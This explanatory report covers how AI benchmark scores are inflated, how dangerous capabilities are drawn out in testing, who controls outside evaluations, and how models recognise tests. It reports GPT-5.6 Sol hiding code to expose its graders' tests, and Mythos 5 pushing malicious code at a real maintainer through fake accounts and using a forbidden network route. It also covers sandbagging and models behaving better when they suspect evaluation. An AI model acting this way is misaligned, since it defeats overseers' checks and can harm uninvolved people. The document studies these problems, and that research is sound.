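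Meta's launch post was literally accurate, since it mentioned an experimental version, but the score came from a model customers couldn't get. Google was more open about a similar difference. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the public Deep Think was not the model that had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that Google called the public one a "variation."

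### When the model has seen the test

Developers train their models on public text and code, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without any intent to cheat, and it raises scores because the model can partly reproduce answers from its training data. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its problems and the human-written fixes were on public websites.

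On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests rejected correct solutions. Software engineers audited 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

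The second reason is leakage. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorized material, over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not specify, and correctly identified roughly which software release had introduced it.

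This is strong evidence that the models had seen particular problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leakage added. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If passing those required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84 percent. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, averaged over five trials, according to Agentpedia. At that score a model fails only 25 problems on average, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. The score alone doesn't show whether it remembered the missing requirements or guessed them from each project's conventions, which is a useful skill.

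A project may also reject a solution that passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Many tests were too strict, but human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4 percent of the tasks checked too little and could let an incomplete fix pass.

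### Humanity's First Exam

Most launch scores measure performance on difficult tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models handle easy ones, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and gave each question six times to each of 18 models.

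Their strictest measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single mistake in six reduces that chance to one-third. The researchers multiply the chances for the four questions and average the products over all the families.

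| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the strict measure. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the questions, they would have averaged about 60 percent (0.969¹⁶). They did better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

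These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. That made the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Human volunteers or staff who answered one question from each family were right 90.8 percent of the time, less often than the top five models on a single try. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human score for consistency. The exam does show that models with similar single-try scores can differ widely in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single-try score and by 29.4 points on reliability.

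### The case for a best-effort score

Developers have good reasons to report what a model can do under favorable conditions. Some users can easily check answers. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, one correct proof in a hundred tries is enough, so pass@100 reflects the model's value better than its single-try score. Companies that use models for programming also build their own tools around them, so a test with only basic tools would be a poor guide to the results they could expect.

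Standard settings can also understate a model's ability. Epoch AI's scores were too low until it upgraded its software. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3 percent on the strict measure at low effort and 67.6 percent at the highest setting, so an outsider who ran only the low setting would have badly underestimated it. Underestimates are a more serious problem in tests for dangerous abilities.

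Sometimes only the developer can measure the full model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent testers could not complete their evaluations of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because its safeguards refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every task. The testers' results fairly described the product customers received, but not the underlying model.

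A best-effort score misleads when readers take it for ordinary performance. The developer can prevent this by disclosing how it got the number.

| What the developer discloses | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and whether customers can use it | Meta's leaderboard score belonged to a model that the public did not have. |
| The prompt, tools and computing effort | Other people can repeat the test and estimate what the same result would cost them. |
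| The number of tries, and the rule for combining them | The same model can score 22 or 94 percent. |
| How many variants and settings it tried | Readers can allow for luck in the highest result. |
| Which problems it left out, and why | Readers can work out the largest possible effect on the score. |
| Who measured the rivals, and with what setup | A lead may come from different test conditions. |
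| What it did to look for leaked questions | Readers can judge how much of the score may be memory. |

A margin of error also helps readers judge whether a difference between scores could be chance. According to Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, Anthropic reported a score of 52.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 on a test of scientific work when it released the model, against 24.7 for Fable 5 and 29.0 for Claude Opus 5, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most √(4.5² + 4.5²), or 6.4 points. Fable 5.1's improvement of 27.9 points over Fable 5 is far too large to be chance, but the 4.3-point difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 could easily be.

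Publishing all the questions would make leakage worse. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private, so outsiders can inspect about a fifth of the exam but cannot train on the rest. However, Google holds the private questions and also has models on the leaderboard, so its rivals have to trust it to keep those questions out of its training data.

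## Tests for dangerous AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026: effort, access and who sets the terms

Developers also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or automate AI research. A developer usually wants a low score on these tests, because that lets it release the model with fewer safeguards, so it benefits from weak elicitation. One try per task, no special tools and no credit for questions the model refuses to answer would be strict conditions for comparing products, but in a test for dangerous abilities they favor the developer.

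Each developer's safety framework sets the thresholds that determine what follows from a score. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives beginners enough real help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement, and describes the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It put Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Those weaknesses would be poor evidence that the model belongs below CB-2 if better tools or prompts could remove them.

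A developer can avoid this problem by assuming that its model has reached a level and adding the safeguards. The developer then gains nothing from a low score at that level, though it still has a reason to want one at the next.

A model's failures in a test are weaker evidence about its capabilities than its successes. Suppose a model can complete one step of an attack in 1 percent of tries. A tester who allows ten tries will see no success 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). An attacker who can check each result and try 500 times will succeed at least once 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Ten failures in a row rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above 26 percent.

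### How testers draw out a dangerous ability

A thorough tester removes the model's refusals, gives it tools, trains it further, lets it try repeatedly and has experts guide it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took most of these steps with gpt-oss-120b, which their employer, OpenAI, was preparing to release. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model like this one, so an attacker could remove its safety training. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

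The researchers first dealt with refusals. One of their tests consists of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Human experts score about 20 percent. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. To remove the refusals, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. Anthropic also tests such "helpful-only" versions. It used one of Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation.

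The researchers then gave the model a web browser for biology, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing raised biology scores substantially. For cybersecurity, they added a terminal where it could run commands and standard hacking software. The model could also use a browser to look up test answers, so they used another model to list websites with published solutions and blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained an answer or, in most cases, the name of a challenge.

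They then trained the model on the dangerous subjects. The biology material included public question sets, questions written with outside specialists, and laboratory instructions in which gpt-oss had to find errors that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use in the final test.

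Repeated tries can help a model. The tester can ask it a question many times and take the most common answer, have it propose several next steps and choose the best, or let it start again until it succeeds.

Expert guidance can include a well-written prompt, hints about the solution, and software that divides a long task among several copies of a model. Wallace and colleagues gave hints in some tests but used fairly simple software, and they acknowledged that other researchers had achieved more with more elaborate setups. An outside tester may also need to learn how to run an unfamiliar model well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

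### What the extra effort gained

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Large gain where the released model had refused | None, because the model never refused |
| Browser | A main source of improvement | Useful in 4 percent of attempts |
| Further training | Gains on many tests, but still below experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions | Slight gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
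| Choosing among several answers or steps | No gain from taking the most common answer | At most four percentage points |
| Retrying until success | | An estimated 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of professional challenges |

The same effort therefore made a large difference in biology and almost none in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the biology gain to the first two steps, which also took the fewest resources. In cybersecurity, the model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, and a few hundred practice challenges did not fix these problems. In tests on five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

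The estimate of 367 tries matters more for some attackers than for others. Someone searching a public program for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but an intruder on a live network risks discovery with each try. If each try had a 1 percent chance of alerting the defenders, the intruder would have only a 2.5 percent chance of making 367 tries unnoticed (0.99³⁶⁷).

The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. But this reasoning holds only if o3's rating was right, and that rating came from OpenAI's own tests. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models to see how much danger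 its release would add. They did not retrain those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was, an error that counted against release.

The researchers listed other ways they might have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might put some of it back. The researchers found some evidence against this last worry. OpenAI had trained o4-mini on about twice as much biology-related data, but it did no better on the biology tests once they had removed its refusals.

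The weak result in cybersecurity is out of date. Models in 2025 failed mostly because they could not carry out long tasks, and models have since improved greatly at those. Within a year OpenAI was treating even the smallest GPT-5.6 model as High in cybersecurity. The method is still useful because it shows how much of a low score comes from refusals and missing tools.

The form of the question may matter too, because an attacker needs a working plan and a multiple-choice test only checks whether a model can pick the right answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested models on the same safety questions in different formats and with different software around the model. The study did not cover weapons or cyberattacks, but Gringras calls extending it to these areas the highest priority and predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions will lead testers to misjudge the risks.

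Greater effort cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to find that limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

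### Low scores on purpose

Sandbagging by a developer would look much like careless testing, because in both cases the public sees a low score and a description of the method. Only a more determined test can show that the score was too low, but an outsider can at least check whether the developer chose demanding settings. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures dangerous capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, "to get an upper bound." That choice works against the company's interest in a low score. OpenAI said it measures safe behavior at the lowest settings it offers to users because these account for most use, but a determined attacker could choose a different setting.

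A developer could also train a model to fail. In 2024 researchers built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a few good examples was often enough. The experiment is not evidence that any company has done this, but it suggests that further training is a good check on sandbagging, whether the developer or the model itself is responsible.

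Outsiders can use this check freely on an open-weight model. With a closed model, they usually work through an API, which lets them send requests and receive answers but not change the model. They then depend on the developer for a version that does not refuse requests and for any further training.

### How long outside testers get

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
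| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

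The last two figures come from METR. The others come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. It leaves out evaluations whose length nobody published, so it may not represent the industry.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. The UK institute had less than a sixth of that time for Opus 4.6. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it tested for three weeks, with access starting four weeks before release.

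A team with finished tasks and working software can run them in a week, but that is too little time to design a new experiment, find out that the model has misunderstood the instructions, and start again. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A developer's list of outside testers is therefore a poor guide to how much testing they did.

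METR has partly solved the problem by relying less on its own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as a supplement. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its finding of a substantial improvement mainly on one task and on Anthropic's information. The developer's information gives METR a broader view than ten days of testing could, but METR's conclusions then depend on that information being complete and correct.

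### Two models, each with two accounts

OpenAI and METR both published findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, as Anthropic and METR did on Claude Opus 5.5. METR focused on whether the models could automate AI research. This ability worries developers because a model that improves its successors could make progress too fast to control.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's finding on AI research | Below OpenAI's High level | No sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI |
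| METR's question | Could the model fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level? | Would the model dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, or had AI already done so? |
| Time for METR's tests | METR gave no figure | 10 business days |
| METR's access | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | The model through an API |
| Developer's power over METR's text | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off the result |
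| Limits that METR stated | No robust measurement of capability | No check of compliance with any policy threshold, and no assessment of alignment |

METR's access to Sol was unusually good because it was "railfree", which apparently means without the usual safeguards, and included the raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Developers often hide this text from customers. It can show whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because it stopped trying.

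Even with this access, METR (2026) could not get a reliable figure for Sol's time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer.

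| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The usual rule gives the most favorable result when the developer wants a low number. The rule is also sensible for measuring honest work, since a model that cheats has not done what the task asked. But a model that can break into its grading software has shown some skill at attacking software, which is relevant to another of OpenAI's risk categories. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

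METR's conclusion gives OpenAI's classification only limited support. OpenAI placed Sol below High for self-improvement, but METR judged only that Sol did not reach Critical, the level above High, which could also be true of a model at High. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." That is fair if readers take "consistent" literally, but METR (2026), whose text Anthropic printed in the system card, warned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

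For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed outside cybersecurity tests by the security company Irregular and by government institutes in the United States and Britain, and a biology test by the American institute. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that Sol answered 99 percent of safe biology questions correctly but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. OpenAI called the safeguards for this launch its "most robust yet." The two statements may be compatible, because SecureBio credits the best results to a combination of model training and filters, and filters can block answers that the model would give. The finding is still a good argument for letting outside testers publish, since a developer might not choose to advertise such a result.

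### Who can require a realistic test

The Pentagon's test office can reject the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan, but no public document gives anyone outside an AI company comparable power over that company's tests.

| Source of the rules | What it asks for | Can an outsider reject a test plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Tests against thresholds that the company sets | No |
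| EU code of practice | Adequate time and resources for evaluations, usually at least 20 business days | No, but the European Commission can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No |
| US voluntary framework | Government access up to 30 days before release | No published power to do so |

A company can revise its own framework, including the thresholds and tests, but outsiders can still compare its conduct with what it promised. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, strengthens this check by allowing penalties against large developers that do not follow their published frameworks. It also requires them to describe outside evaluators' role. The law does not prescribe how hard a developer must try to draw out a dangerous ability, so a company can comply with a weak test if it describes the test accurately.

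The EU code covers test methods in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information and run its own evaluations of the most powerful models, so it can challenge a poor test afterward. However, developers do not need its approval before they begin testing.

The American arrangement is harder to describe because the government has not published it. A June 2026 executive order, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as aimed mainly at cybersecurity risks, called for a "voluntary framework" for sharing advanced models with the government. Just Security pointed out that the order creates no mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration could lawfully impose it only under an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

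On June 12 the administration used an existing statute, export control law, against Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew them until July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. The apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. One jailbreak could be a good reason to re-examine the safeguards, but it does not show how much dangerous help a model can give.

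Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only." The government can therefore delay a release in practice, but developers and the public do not know what test result would lead it to do so, or how hard its testers try. The framework also leaves out open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. Testing before release matters most for these models because a developer cannot take them back.

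A government also has to decide which models to test. Tech Policy Press argued that training compute is a convenient trigger for testing but a poor definition of danger, because later training can change a model's capabilities without crossing the compute limit. It recommended pairing any trigger with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training. The gpt-oss experiment supports this argument for biology, where a comparatively small amount of extra training, with a browser, raised scores substantially.

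### The case for company control, and the case against

Developers have good reasons to keep some control over these tests. A full account of how to get a model to help with weapons could teach an attacker to do it, which is why Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the retrained models private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that details of the company's computing and training are commercially sensitive, and that evaluators need to understand how tests of the most advanced models can go wrong. Few people outside the companies have the experience to understand this.

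Testing can also delay a release. OpenAI objected to making government access before release a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. This objection is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, since the same model can help to find a flaw and to repair it. It supports planning tests early more than it supports keeping them short, because outside testers can start with an unfinished version of the model.

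Anthropic has responded by giving outsiders more access. In October 2026 it announced that it had started to give a METR team access like that of an employee. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. This access is much better than a few days with a finished product, and it lets METR study unreleased systems.

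Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Money is less of a concern, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. Developers cooperated in 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator has some reason not to offend a company if it needs that company's permission to test the next model.

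METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews are evidence against the claim that METR merely endorses its hosts. They do not answer Gyges' objection about authority, because METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic change the report or delay a model.

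The right to publish also has limits. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said OpenAI had informally agreed to check the report only for confidential information, and that METR had changed no conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

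METR's later agreement with Anthropic at least allowed METR to disclose that the company had removed material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did so. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to examine it.

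Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers secrecy a greater obstacle than a shortage of auditors. Auditors check a company's claims against an accepted standard, but Cotra argues that, for the risk of losing control of AI, companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and researchers do not yet have a settled method of measuring whether a powerful system might resist human control. Cotra's argument is strongest for this risk, because outside researchers could help develop the methods and publication would help attackers relatively little. Publishing evidence about biological weapons is more dangerous, so it may be better to let several independent teams see the full evidence in confidence and to give them the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

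## Models that recognize a test, 2024 to 2026

Developers and outside testers choose the conditions of an AI test, but the model may recognize that it is being tested. A GMD kill vehicle has only the reference data that engineers load into it, whereas a language model's training data include descriptions of AI tests and sometimes the tests themselves. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a likely test, a good result is evidence only of how it behaves under those conditions.

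### How a model can tell

Test scenarios often contain artificial details, such as a company with a generic name or an inbox in which every message matters to the plot. They may also include a convenient temptation, such as an unprotected file with exactly the secret the model would need for blackmail. A model can also recognize a test by its format if it was trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions or on a published account of a similar test.

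Anthropic chose not to publish the full results of one of its own sets of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The set consisted of many variants of three stories. In each story the model had an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Because the variants were so similar, the company expected that the model had also realized it was being tested in those where it did not say so.

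The computer that runs a test can also reveal the test's purpose. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was running the sandbox, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

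### Recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may recognize a test without saying so or changing its behavior, and may also mention a test but behave as usual, so recognition, mention and behavior each need separate evidence. In a UK AISI report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what Claude Mythos 5 wrote during simulated hacking exercises with what it answered afterward. The model raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked what the evaluation was for, it named alignment 45 percent of the time.

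Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested probably understates how often it recognizes a test, because it may not write down everything that affects its behavior. Asking the model about the purpose of an evaluation probably overstates recognition, because the question reveals that there was an evaluation.

The effect on behavior depends on what the model believes about the test.

| What the model believes | What it may do | Error in the test result |
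|---|---|---|
| Someone is checking its conduct | Avoid misconduct | Misconduct looks rarer than it is in real use |
| The people and systems around it are simulated | Go ahead, because nobody will suffer | Misconduct looks more common than it is in real use |
| Someone is measuring a dangerous ability | Fail on purpose | The ability looks weaker than it is |

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore count simulation awareness separately from evaluation awareness. A model can have both, and they can push its behavior in opposite directions.

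### Measuring recognition

The term evaluation awareness comes from Needham and colleagues (2025), according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts from public benchmarks, real conversations and agents at work came from evaluations. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best models did far better than chance but worse than the human baseline. Both people and models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents using tools than in transcripts of chats.

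*EvalDetectBench* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement with newer and more varied data. A model reads a transcript and answers a question about whether it comes from an evaluation or real use, and the researchers combine its answers to many such questions.

| Transcripts | Chat | Agents at work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 315 | 98 | 413 |
| Real use | 188 | 145 | 333 |

A judge could be right in 460 of 746 cases, or 62 percent, without reading any transcripts, by labeling every chat a test and every agent transcript real. The researchers keep chat and agent data separate, and scoring each type on its own rules out this strategy. But the evaluation transcripts also tend to be short questions and answers, and a model that recognizes an exam question by its style may not recognize a carefully staged test of its honesty. Judging a finished transcript on request also differs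 from noticing a test during a long assignment.

Researchers can also look for recognition inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes training a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal signals, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. This shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe might also have picked up a difference in topic or style unrelated to testing.

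Models appear to be recognizing tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal signals can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behavior. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview also seemed more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6.

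### Evidence that awareness changes behavior

A model that mentions tests more often and also behaves better may do both because it is more careful in general. To show that recognizing a test causes the better behavior, researchers have to change the model's awareness of the test and keep the rest of the test the same.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about written principles against covert action, such as withholding information that the user would want. Covert actions became much rarer, but the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers intervened in the models' written reasoning, awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. Awareness therefore probably accounts for some,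 but not necessarily all, of the improvement after training. The inserted sentences may also have worked partly as instructions, since a model that reads "this is a test of honesty" in its own reasoning has also been reminded to be honest.

Anthropic instead intervened on a model's internal signals. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the company found that signals for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. The same signals were active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail. Anthropic then suppressed these signals with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in a model's internal activity as it runs. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

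Suspicion of a test may have been holding the misbehavior back. But a signal associated with AI safety may also carry some of the model's ordinary caution, so suppressing it could remove both. Comparing the result with equally strong changes to unrelated signals would help rule out general damage to the model, but it would not separate suspicion from caution if they share a signal.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 independently, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness." The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, considered awareness a real but secondary influence. The model had also improved in tests that gave it too little context to distinguish them from real use. This is good evidence of some real improvement, although tests with little context may offer fewer chances for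 elaborate misconduct.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 a test of hacking ability had effects outside the test environment. UK AISI was running seven models through capture-the-flag exercises on simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, it deliberately used permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what the models could do. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

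Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

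The institute's setup contributed to some of the trouble. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), errors in some tasks put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. These runs are a fair test of whether a model will stop at a stated limit, even though an impossible task is a poor measure of hacking ability.

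Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was in an exercise, but it treated real developers on the code-sharing site as part of the scenario. Yet its reasoning at one point called the site "genuinely real," according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In August the institute was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action," as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

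To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode without an internet connection. Because a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the software periodically has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications to convey that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its commands. In separate trials, the researchers stopped to ask the model about the maintainer.

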